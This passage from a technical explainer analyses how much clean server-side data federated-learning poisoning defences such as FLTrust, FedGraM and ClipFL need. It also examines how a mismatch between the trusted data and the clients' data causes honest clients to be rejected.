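In a round with 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, a server with 100 clean examples would reject about 17 honest clients and accept about four malicious ones. With 1,000 examples, it would reject one honest client every two rounds and accept one malicious client about every eight rounds.

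Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the server with 100 examples rejected only models that got at least six more examples wrong than the global model, it would reject about 4% of honest updates but accept about 56% of malicious ones.

Smaller harms take far more data to detect. To keep both error rates at 5% with the threshold halfway between the two cases, the server needs about

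n = 4 × 1.645² × q/d²

examples, where d is the loss of accuracy it wants to detect and 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% in one tail. With q = 10%, this comes to about 430 examples for a loss of 5 points and 11,000 for a loss of 1 point. An attacker who can attack in every round may be content with 1 point at a time.

Averaging a client's scores over several rounds reduces the random variation from each round's training, but if the server always uses the same 100 examples, the sampling error from those examples remains. Measuring loss instead of accuracy usually gives more information per example, as the earlier comparison of loss-based and error-based rejection suggested.

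### Rare groups

If a group makes up 1% of the data, the chance that 100 random examples include none from that group is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The server would need 299 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one.

One example is still not enough to judge how a model treats the group, since a good model may get that example wrong. Measuring accuracy within the group to a standard error of 3 points takes about 100 examples from the group, and collecting that many takes about 10,000 random examples. Overall accuracy is too coarse to detect an attack on the group. If the model's accuracy on the group fell from 90% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points, less than one standard error even with 1,000 examples.

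The operator could use fewer examples by deliberately collecting 100 from the group, but it has to know that the group exists. Combining attributes also produces many groups. Ten classes, five regions and two device types make 100 combinations, and 100 examples of each make 10,000 again. Checking each combination separately also makes false alarms more likely. If each check wrongly flags an honest client 5% of the time and the checks are independent, 100 checks will flag almost every honest client at least once. Stricter thresholds would prevent this, but they need more examples per group to catch the same attacks.

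### Backdoors without the trigger

More validation data does not help the server detect a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the data. Suppose a backdoored model gives the same output as a clean one on every input without the trigger. The two models will then have the same accuracy and loss on 100 ordinary examples or on a million. A larger set would only give the server stronger evidence of a true fact, that the models are equally good on ordinary inputs.

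Some triggers occur naturally, such as an airline's livery on a plane. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the server needs about 30,000 random examples for a 95% chance of including one.

Servers with small trusted sets stop some backdoors by countering side effects of the attack, such as unusually long updates. With 100 root examples, none containing triggers, FLTrust kept the success rate of the backdoor attack with scaled updates to 3% or less on all six of the datasets that Cao and colleagues used. That attack depends on very long updates, and FLTrust rescales every update. If an attacker can plant a backdoor with updates of ordinary length and direction, the server has no such side effect to detect.

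### What FLTrust's theorem requires

Cao and colleagues also give a mathematical bound that includes the size of the root dataset. It rests on several assumptions:

- The expected loss is strongly convex, so it has one lowest point and curves upwards in every direction. It is also smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate.
- Gradients vary randomly from sample to sample, but extreme values are rare.
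- The root dataset and every client's data are independent samples from the same distribution.
- Each client takes one training step per round.

Let w* be the best possible model, wᵗ the global model after t rounds, m the number of root examples and d the number of model parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for any number of malicious clients, the theorem states that

‖wᵗ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ

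where α is the step size and

Δ₁ = σ₁ √(2/m) √(d log 6 + log(3/δ))

ρ = 1 − √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) − 24αΔ₂ − 2αL

Here σ₁ measures how much gradients vary along any one direction, and μ and L are the lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss. Δ₂ is another sampling term, which also shrinks as m grows. If ρ lies between 0 and 1, the first part of the bound shrinks toward zero over the rounds, leaving an error of 12αΔ₁/ρ however long training lasts.

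This remaining error grows roughly with √(d/m). For 100 root examples, 100,000 parameters and δ = 0.05, Δ₁ is about 60σ₁. With 500 examples it is 27σ₁, and reducing it to σ₁ would take about 360,000 examples, six times the size of the MNIST training set. The network that Cao and colleagues trained on MNIST had more than 100,000 parameters, so the figures for it would be higher.

The bound is so loose partly because it allows for random error of the same size in all 100,000 directions. A real network's gradients may vary much more in some directions than in others.

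A more basic problem is that ρ is negative even with unlimited root data. The term √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) is a standard limit on how far one gradient step of size α = μ/(2L²) shrinks the distance to w*. With that step size, 2αL equals μ/L, which is large enough to make ρ negative. A smaller step does not help, because it is only guaranteed to shrink the distance by a fraction αμ, while the bound adds back the larger 2αL. The theorem for DiverseFL has the same flaw, so the case for small root datasets rests on experiments.

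### Fifty to 500 root examples

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with root datasets of 50 to 500 examples on MNIST-0.5, their unevenly divided version of MNIST, with 20 of the 100 clients malicious. They found 100 examples sufficient. At that size, FLTrust had an error of 0.05 or 0.06 under every attack, compared with 0.04 for plain averaging without an attack, and the backdoor almost never worked. Larger root datasets lowered the error only slightly.

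MNIST is an easy task with ten common classes, and the root examples were drawn at random from the clients' own pool. A random set of 100 examples will almost certainly include every digit, but with 100 equally common classes, it would miss about 37 of them.

Cao and colleagues also used 100 examples on the other five datasets and got good results, but they did not vary the number. Those 100 examples equaled about 0.2% of the clients' training images for MNIST but 2.5% for the tissue dataset, where the average client had only 100 images.

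### Other sizes that worked

Later systems have reported success with both smaller and larger sets, but they measured different things and faced different threats.

| System | Clean examples | What the server measures | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 100 | Direction of each update | Malicious updates of several kinds |
| FedGraM | One per class | How far apart a model places different classes | Updates meant to lower overall accuracy |
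| Federated Behavioural Shields | 250, or 89 for the smallest dataset | Errors on each example, and where the model's decisions change | Malicious or noisy clients |
| ClipFL | 5,000 | Accuracy, over many rounds | Clients with at least half their labels at risk of error |

*FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the smallest set, with one example of every class. The server runs each client's model on these examples and takes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an input before it outputs a label. It scales each embedding to length 1 and calculates the cosine between every pair. These cosines form a table called the Gram matrix, G. A good model separates the classes, so its cosines are low. The server scores the model by the norm of G, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A high score indicates a bad model.

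If the embeddings of two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.2, the norm is √(1 + 1 + 0.2² + 0.2²), or 1.44. If the similarity is 0.9, it is 1.90. With ten classes, the score combines 45 pairs, whereas accuracy on the same ten examples can take only 11 values.

The server removes the 30% of models with the highest scores and averages the rest. This is a lenient test. In the main experiments, each round used 50 of 500 clients, and about five of the 50 were malicious. The server removed 15 models, so it would still remove all five malicious ones even if ten of the 45 honest models had higher scores.

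The entries below show percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the most uneven data. MinMax and MinSum keep malicious updates close to honest ones, while MPAF uses fake clients that all pull the global model towards the same bad one. The ERR rule rejects clients according to their effect on the error rate. FedRoLa compares the layers of clients' updates and uses no clean data.

| Rule | MinMax | MinSum | MPAF |
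|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 39.6 | 17.2 | 25.9 |
| ERR | 50.5 | 18.0 | 30.0 |
| FedRoLa | 70.3 | 70.3 | 57.2 |
| FedGraM | 69.5 | 64.9 | 69.6 |

FedGraM did far better than ERR with only ten examples. It did not beat FedRoLa under MinMax or MinSum, so clean data were not essential against those attacks. Wu and colleagues recorded each model's highest test accuracy during training, which overstates the final accuracy of any rule whose model later got worse.

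The ten examples have to cover every class. When the server had examples of only some classes, FedGraM still worked against certain attacks but failed against MinSum on all three datasets tested.

In *Federated Behavioural Planes*, Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) used 250 server examples for most datasets and reported that about this many can be enough. Their defence, Federated Behavioural Shields, combines a score based on the model's errors on individual examples with one based on counterfactuals, which are small changes to an input that would make the model change its prediction. A client whose counterfactuals differ from the other clients' gets less weight. The server averages the scores over 30 rounds.

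Fenoglio and colleagues found that predictive performance alone did not reliably identify malicious clients when data were non-IID, because some honest clients also performed badly round after round. More validation data would not solve this problem, because it does not come from sampling error. If an honest client's model really is ten points worse on the server's data, a larger sample will only make the estimate of that gap more precise and the client's rejection more certain.

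ClipFL used a much larger set. In its main tests, the clients held 45,000 images and the server 5,000, or 11% as many. Morafah and colleagues also remark that 1–5% of the total data (roughly 500 to 2,500 images for a dataset of this size) was enough for significant improvements, but they don't give accuracy figures for the different sizes.

The remark is plausible because badly labelled data greatly reduce a model's accuracy. If wrong labels lower the accuracy of a client's model by 20 points and q is 40%, the formula above requires only about 110 examples. ClipFL also evaluates each client about eight times before deciding whether to remove it. When Morafah and colleagues shortened this evaluation stage from 80 rounds to 30, leaving about three evaluations per client, ClipFL identified bad clients less accurately.

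However, a percentage is a poor guide to how much clean data other federations need. Sampling error depends on the number of examples and hardly at all on how much data the clients hold. One per cent is 450 images if the clients hold 45,000 and 100,000 if they hold ten million, but the server does not need 200 times as many examples to detect the same loss of accuracy.

### Do direction and embedding tests need fewer examples?

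A server probably needs fewer clean examples to compute a useful reference update than to measure accuracy reliably. Each example adds only a right or wrong answer to an accuracy score, but it adds a number for every parameter to a reference update. Random errors in those numbers largely cancel when the server calculates the cosine similarity between the reference update and a client's update.

In the earlier rough calculation for FLTrust, a reference update from 100 examples had a cosine of 0.10 with an honest client's update. If the server's random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, the cosine is about 0.03 with ten examples, 0.07 with 50 and 0.19 with 500. Random directions in a space of 100,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even ten examples would separate honest updates from random ones. FLTrust also divides each trust score by the total,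 so if all honest scores fall together, the honest clients' shares stay the same. This may explain why increasing the root dataset from 100 to 500 examples made so little difference.

A larger root dataset still helps against an attacker who knows the reference update. Such an attacker can send an update halfway between the reference and a perpendicular, harmful direction, so that the update's cosine with the reference is 0.71. By the same calculation, this malicious client would get as much weight as 21 honest clients if the server had 10 root examples, 7 honest clients if it had 100, and 4 if it had 500.

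The calculation assumes that random errors spread evenly over all the parameters. If they were concentrated in 100 directions, unrelated updates would typically have cosines of about 0.1, as large as the honest clients' cosine with 100 root examples. The cosine's advantage over accuracy could then disappear.

For embeddings, the most direct evidence is a small demonstration by Wu and colleagues. They ran the MinSum attack on CIFAR-10 and scored each client's model after the fifth round. The Gram matrix norm, calculated from ten examples, separated malicious models from honest ones better than accuracy on 100 examples did. They tested only one attack, and the result may not hold later in training, because accuracy is least informative early on, when even honest models have learned little.

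An embedding test can also miss poisoned models. FedGraM checks whether a model separates the classes, but not whether it labels them correctly. Wu and colleagues designed an attack in which malicious clients train their models to push all embeddings apart and ignore the labels. With an almost even mix of classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 22.0%. It recovered to 72.3% when the server applied the trimmed mean to the models that had passed the test. A second example of each class would let the server check whether a model places two images of the same class, such as two dogs, close together, which the malicious models are trained not to do.

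FedGraM's experiments also show that FLTrust can work well with a small root dataset in one federation and fail in another. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, FLTrust reached 78.9% accuracy with 50 clients that all took part in every round, but only 42.2% with 500 clients, a tenth of which took part in each round. Plain averaging scored 67.6% in the larger federation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the server's model, which trains in every round, becomes a poor standard for clients that train only occasionally. This explanation is incomplete, because in FLTrust the server and the clients start each round from the same global model, and the two tests also used different networks.

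An accuracy check can work better than a direction test even with much less clean data. In SLVR's experiments, an accuracy check on 210 examples resisted adaptive attacks much better than a cosine-similarity rule whose cut-off was set using 10,000.

An operator can check whether its validation set is large enough by randomly splitting it in half and scoring the same client updates with each half. If the two halves often lead to different clients being rejected, the set is too small for that aggregation rule. Consistent rejections are weaker evidence that the set is sufficient, because both halves may lack the same rare group or backdoor trigger.

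## What happens when the clean data differ from the clients' data?

A trusted set can be large, clean and correctly labelled but still come from a different population than the clients' data. The server then favours updates that fit the trusted set, and honest clients whose data differ from it lose influence over the model. The harm depends on how the two populations differ and how the aggregation rule uses the trusted set.

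### Four kinds of mismatch

| What differs | Example | Effect on the server's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Class mix | Half the server's photographs show dogs, but only a tenth of the clients' do | Updates that improve dog recognition get too much weight |
| Inputs for the same classes | The server has handwritten digits, and the clients have photographs of house numbers | Improvements on house numbers go unnoticed |
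| Labelling | Two hospitals use different size limits for a "suspicious" lesion | Correct labels look like errors |
| Change over time | A hospital buys a new scanner after the server has collected its data | Any of the above, often getting worse |

If x is an input and y its label, the first kind changes P(y), how common each label is. The second changes P(x | y), what the inputs with a given label look like. The third changes P(y | x), which label an input gets.

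Labelling differences can be surprisingly damaging late in training. Suppose the server and an honest hospital agree on 70% of cases and give opposite labels to the other 30%. Early in training, the model gives every label a probability of 0.5, so every example has a weight of 0.5 in the update. The agreed cases then contribute 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to each update and the disputed ones 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the contributions from the two groups are perpendicular, the cosine between the server's update and the hospital's is (0.35² − 0.15²)/(0.35² + 0.15²), or 0.69.

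Later in training, the model gives the right label 95% probability on the agreed cases but still gives each label 50% on the disputed ones, because hospitals with both conventions have trained it. The agreed cases then contribute 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the cosine falls to −0.90. FLTrust would give the hospital no weight, although its labels match the server's on most cases and it has made no mistakes.

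### A reference that points the wrong way

In the earlier example with four clients, the server's reference update was (1, 0), and FLTrust gave the two malicious clients only 3% of the weight. Suppose the server's data instead come from a source where only the second parameter matters, so the reference is (0, 1). The clients' updates stay the same.

| Client update | Cosine with (0, 1) | Trust score | Share of the weight |
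|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), honest | 0.447 | 0.447 | 29% |
| (1, −1), honest | −0.707 | 0 | 0% |
| (−10, 1), malicious | 0.100 | 0.100 | 6% |
| (0.5, 10), malicious | 0.999 | 0.999 | 65% |

The weighted average changes from (0.79, −0.03) to about (0.23, 0.78). Only the first parameter matters on the clients' data, so the model makes less than a third of the progress it made with the right reference. The second malicious client did not need to know the server's data, because its update happened to point in the same direction as the reference.

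Collecting more examples from the same source would not correct this. If g₀ is the server's reference and g* the direction that suits the clients' data, the average squared error is

E‖g₀ − g*‖² = ‖b‖² + σ²/m

where b is the gap between the source's true direction and g*, σ² measures the variation between examples, and m is the number of examples. Here b is the difference between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so ‖b‖² is 2. If σ² is 10, the error is 3 with ten examples, 2.1 with 100 and 2.001 with 10,000.

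### FLTrust with a biased root dataset

Cao and colleagues tested the first kind of mismatch by changing the class mix of FLTrust's 100 root examples. They drew a set share of the examples, called the bias probability, from one class and the rest at random from the other classes. With ten equally common classes, a bias probability of 0.1 matches the clients' overall mix, and at 1.0 all the root examples come from one class. The table entries are error rates with 20% of the clients malicious, except in the last column.

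| Dataset | Matching mix, adaptive attack | Bias 0.4, adaptive attack | Bias 0.6, adaptive attack | Bias 0.8, adaptive attack | Bias 0.8, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, evenly divided | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, unevenly divided | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
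| Smartphone motion | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Tissue images | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate bias on every dataset. At a bias of 0.4, its error rose by at most 0.07, on CIFAR-10. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it failed abruptly on most datasets, probably in part because it had so few examples of the other classes. At a bias of 0.8, only 20 examples cover the other nine classes, and a random draw of 20 misses about one of them on average.

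The last column shows that an operator who monitors only ordinary accuracy can miss a failed defence until an attack comes. On the tissue images, a bias of 0.8 left the error at 0.13 without an attack, but the adaptive attack raised it to 0.89. CIFAR-10 was the exception, since training failed there even without an attack.

The adaptive attack was not always the most harmful. On evenly divided MNIST at a bias of 0.6, it raised the error only to 0.12, while the attack designed against Krum raised it to 0.89. The table may therefore understate the danger at moderate biases. The backdoor attack with scaled updates succeeded on at most 6% of targeted inputs at every bias up to 0.8, which fits the earlier finding that rescaling provides most of the protection against that attack.

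The effect was less abrupt in a newer test. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) ran FLTrust on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and measured the accuracy lost when 20% of the clients carried out the paper's own attack.

| Bias probability | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.91% | 8.83 points |
| 0.3 | 71.52% | 9.95 points |
| 0.5 | 68.50% | 10.25 points |
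| 0.7 | 61.90% | 14.82 points |
| 0.9 | 60.22% | 17.11 points |

Purchase has 100 classes, so an even split would put 1% of the root dataset in each. Even the lowest bias tested puts 10% in one class, so the results do not include a matching root dataset. At a bias of 0.9, a root dataset of 100 examples has only ten for the other 99 classes, so at least 89 classes are missing. FLTrust still reached 60% accuracy without an attack, whereas on CIFAR-10 it was no better than guessing at a bias of 0.8. The bias at which FLTrust fails evidently varies between datasets. The attack also used no knowledge of the defence, so an attacker who knew about the biased root dataset might do more harm.

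Both experiments changed only the class mix, so the results do not show how FLTrust copes with new inputs or different labels.

### Clients whose data change

Choi and colleagues tested the effect of introducing new kinds of input for the same classes. They began with 100 clients that held MNIST digits. At intervals of 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 of these clients switched to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, or 20 new clients with SVHN data joined. The server's public validation set contained only MNIST and stayed the same.

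Two of the checks that relied on this set rejected every SVHN update. One limits an update's length and the other limits its distance from a reference update, and the SVHN updates were far too long to pass either. Honest clients with unfamiliar data can be expected to send long updates, because larger prediction errors tend to produce them. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on a familiar digit and 0.2 on a house number, its error is 80 times as large on the house number (0.8 against 0.01).

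Replacing the public data would not have been enough. Choi and colleagues report that a third check, which used no public data and based its length limit on the median length of the clients' own updates, had the same problem. When most clients still have familiar data, the median is low, and the newcomers' updates exceed the limit.

SLVR, which tests updates on examples shared by the clients, adapted to the change and kept improving. But Choi and colleagues had switched off SLVR's limit on update length to study the accuracy check alone. That limit is also a multiple of the median length, so it might have rejected the SVHN clients too. A fairer comparison would have left it on or loosened the limits in the other checks.

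SLVR's protection against dishonest scores can also work against clients whose data differ from the majority's. Suppose the operator expects ten malicious clients, and 20 of the 100 clients have switched to SVHN. About 79% of the 21-member committees then have five or fewer SVHN members. If those members give an SVHN update its highest scores, trimming the top five scores removes all of theirs, and only clients with MNIST data decide the result. The consequences are limited because SLVR rejects only the ten lowest-ranked clients, so ten of the SVHN clients would get through even if all 20 ranked last.

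### When the class mix hardly mattered

*VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026) found that changing the validation set's class mix made little difference to accuracy in an experiment on detecting intrusions in networks of connected devices. The server uses the validation set to choose which clients take part in each round. It measures how much each participant's model lowers the validation loss, compares that gain with the best in the round, and averages the client's last five results. The client's reputation is this average multiplied by log(1 + p), where p is the number of rounds the client has joined. After 15 rounds of random selection, the server picks the seven clients with the highest reputations and three others at random.

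They ran the system with two validation sets. The first had 110,407 examples in the natural mix of 15 classes, in which normal traffic made up 18% and the rarest class 0.1%. The second had 150 examples of each class, or 2,250 in total.

| Measure on the same test set | Natural mix | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.85% | 81.61% |
| Macro F1 | 64.22% | 63.74% |
| Precision | 80.26% | 73.91% |

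For each class, macro F1 combines precision (the share of the model's detections that are right) and recall (the share of cases it finds), then averages over the classes. Lakas and Ferrag write that every measure changed by less than one percentage point, but precision fell by 6.35 points in their results. That fall could be due to chance, because there were only three runs per validation set and the results differed widely between runs. The validation sets also differed in both size and mix, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

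Their explanation is that any bias in the validation set affects the loss both before and after the update, so it largely cancels in the subtraction. The subtraction removes the effect of the examples' overall difficulty, but not the effect of the class mix. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.2 on one class and raises it by 0.1 on another. If 90% of the validation examples are from the first class and 10% from the second, the loss falls by 0.17. If the proportions are reversed, it rises by 0.07, and the same client appears harmful instead of helpful.

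A better explanation is that the change was mild and mistakes did little harm. The largest class went from 18% to 7% of the validation set, no class was missing, and both sets came from the same source. In FLTrust's hardest tests, by contrast, one class made up 80% or 100% of the root dataset. VARS-FL also assumes honest clients. A client it misjudges takes part less often, but can still be picked for one of the three random places. FLTrust has to limit malicious clients in every round, and a wrong reference can give them most of the weight. The result is therefore encouraging for choosing among honest clients, but it is not evidence that a poisoning defence can ignore the class mix. Lakas and Ferrag caution that the server may undervalue clients with classes missing from its validation set.

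### Correcting the class mix

If the server knows the clients' class mix, it can weight each trusted example by the clients' share of its class divided by the server's share, although this can't correct for a class with no trusted examples. If the clients have ten equally common classes and 80 of the server's 100 examples come from one class, each of those 80 gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and each of the other 20 gets 0.1/0.022 = 4.5. The reference then has the right mix on average, but it depends heavily on those 20 examples. The weighted set is equivalent to (Σw)²/Σw², or about 25, evenly drawn examples, which may be enough for a direction test on an easy task.

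Scoring each class separately, as FedVal does, avoids the need to know the clients' mix of classes. The server can measure the loss on dogs accurately whether dogs make up 10% or 50% of its set, as long as it has enough of them; a score based on two dogs is mostly noise. Separate scores do little about other kinds of mismatch. A client whose update improves the model on photographed 7s may show no gain on the server's handwritten 7s. If the server and an honest client label a class differently, the client will score worst on that class.

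### Combining the reference with the clients' opinion

A server that doubts its reference can also look at what most clients agree on. It groups similar updates and treats the average of the largest group as a second reference. Each client then gets the score

γT + (1 − γ)C

where T is the clipped cosine with the server's reference, C is the clipped cosine with the largest group's average, and γ lies between 0 and 1. If most clients have a low T, the server can suspect its own data and lower γ.

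Suppose seven honest clients send the update (1, 0), three malicious clients send (0, 1), and the server's biased data produce the reference (0, 1). FLTrust would give the malicious clients all the weight. With γ = 0.2, each honest client scores 0.8 and each malicious client scores 0.2, so the malicious clients together get about 10% of the weight.

The same rule does harm when the reference is right and most clients are malicious. With a reference of (1, 0), four honest clients and six malicious ones, FLTrust would give the malicious clients no weight. But most values of T are zero here too, so the server lowers γ to 0.2, and the malicious clients get 86% of the weight. The server cannot distinguish a bad reference from a malicious majority using the scores alone. Combining the scores therefore makes the defence less dependent on a representative trusted set, but the defence again needs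 an honest majority.

It also does not help an honest client whose data differ from both the server's and the other clients'. If the server's reference and the largest group both point along (1, 0), the only client with a rare class still sends (0, 1) and scores zero.

### Replacing the data and weighting sources

The remedies so far use information the server already has. Fresh data can add what is missing, such as house numbers or scans from a new machine. The operator should usually keep the old data and add the fresh data to it, because many clients may not have changed. If 20 clients with the new kind of data join 100 existing clients, and all hold similar amounts, the new kind should make up about a sixth of the trusted set.

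Refreshing the trusted set takes time, and the server may reject the new clients in the meantime. A sudden change in what clients send could also be the start of an attack rather than a real change in the world, so an operator that updates the trusted set automatically could add the attacker's examples to it.

An operator with several possible sources has to decide how much to rely on each. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, proposed a method for learning from many datasets of unknown quality with the help of a small trusted one. For each source i, they measure the discrepancy dᵢ, the largest difference between a model's loss on that source and its loss on the trusted set, over all the models under consideration. They then choose weights αᵢ, which add up to 1, to minimise

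Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the size of source i and λ is a setting. The first term penalises sources that differ from the trusted set. The second penalises relying on too few examples.

If two sources have 100 examples each, λ = 1, and their discrepancies are 0.05 and 0.08, the best weights are about 0.61 and 0.39. The second source is still used because the benefit of more data outweighs its slightly worse match. If its discrepancy is 0.30 instead, it gets no weight.

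The method treats the trusted set as the standard. If the server used the method to weight clients and the trusted set came from the wrong population, honest clients would have large discrepancies and lose weight, as they do under FLTrust. The method is more promising for building the trusted set. An operator could compare several public datasets with a few verified examples from consenting users, then give more weight to the datasets that resemble the users' data. However, those examples must be representative, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of each dataset's discrepancy.

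### Who bears the false rejections?

The clients most likely to lose weight in the aggregation are those whose data the operator found hardest to collect. Choi and colleagues give the examples of new hospitals from another region with different patients, and specialised clinics with their own practices. These hospitals may have joined the federation because the existing model served their patients badly, but their unusual data also make their updates look suspicious.

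A group of clients can lose most of its influence even if the server rejects none of its members. Suppose 20% of clients have an average trust score of 0.02 and the other 80% have an average of 0.10. The smaller group then gets about 5% of the weight (0.004/0.084). This loss may last, because the model learns little from the group, so its error on the group's data stays high and the group's updates continue to differ from everyone else's.

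Overall accuracy can hide this loss, as it did in the earlier figures for rare groups. The loss may not appear at all if the operator's test data come from the same source as its trusted set.

### Detecting a mismatch without seeing client data

The server can look for a mismatch in the scores it already gives to clients. If most clients score near zero round after round, either the reference is wrong or most clients are malicious. An operator that knows its clients, such as a group of hospitals, can usually rule out a malicious majority. It can also compare average scores by region, language or type of device, if the law allows. A group that scores low in every round deserves a closer look, although the cause could also be an attacker who registered many fake clients in one region.

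Clients can report their class mix through secure aggregation, so that the server sees only the average. Malicious clients can lie, but the damage is limited if the system checks that each client's reported proportions are valid and add up to 1. If 20% of the clients lie, a class that makes up 10% of the honest clients' data could appear to make up anything from 8% to 28%. The server could still detect a root dataset in which 80% of the examples belong to one class, but not a difference in inputs or labelling between the root dataset and the clients' data.

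A pilot with vetted clients can uncover more kinds of mismatch. The operator trains one model with the trusted set and another with plain averaging, and each client tests both on its own data and reports the results. If plain averaging does much better for one group of clients, the trusted set is probably hurting the model's performance on that group's data. The operator should then repeat the pilot with simulated attacks, because FLTrust's results on the tissue images show that a mismatched set can look harmless until someone attacks.

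None of these checks can prove that a particular low-scoring group is honest. For that, the operator needs a few verified examples from the group, perhaps collected with consent and labelled by someone it trusts. The operator can then calculate a new reference from these examples and score the group's updates again. Honest updates should now score higher. Updates that work against the group's own task should still score low, though a backdoor might pass this test as well.
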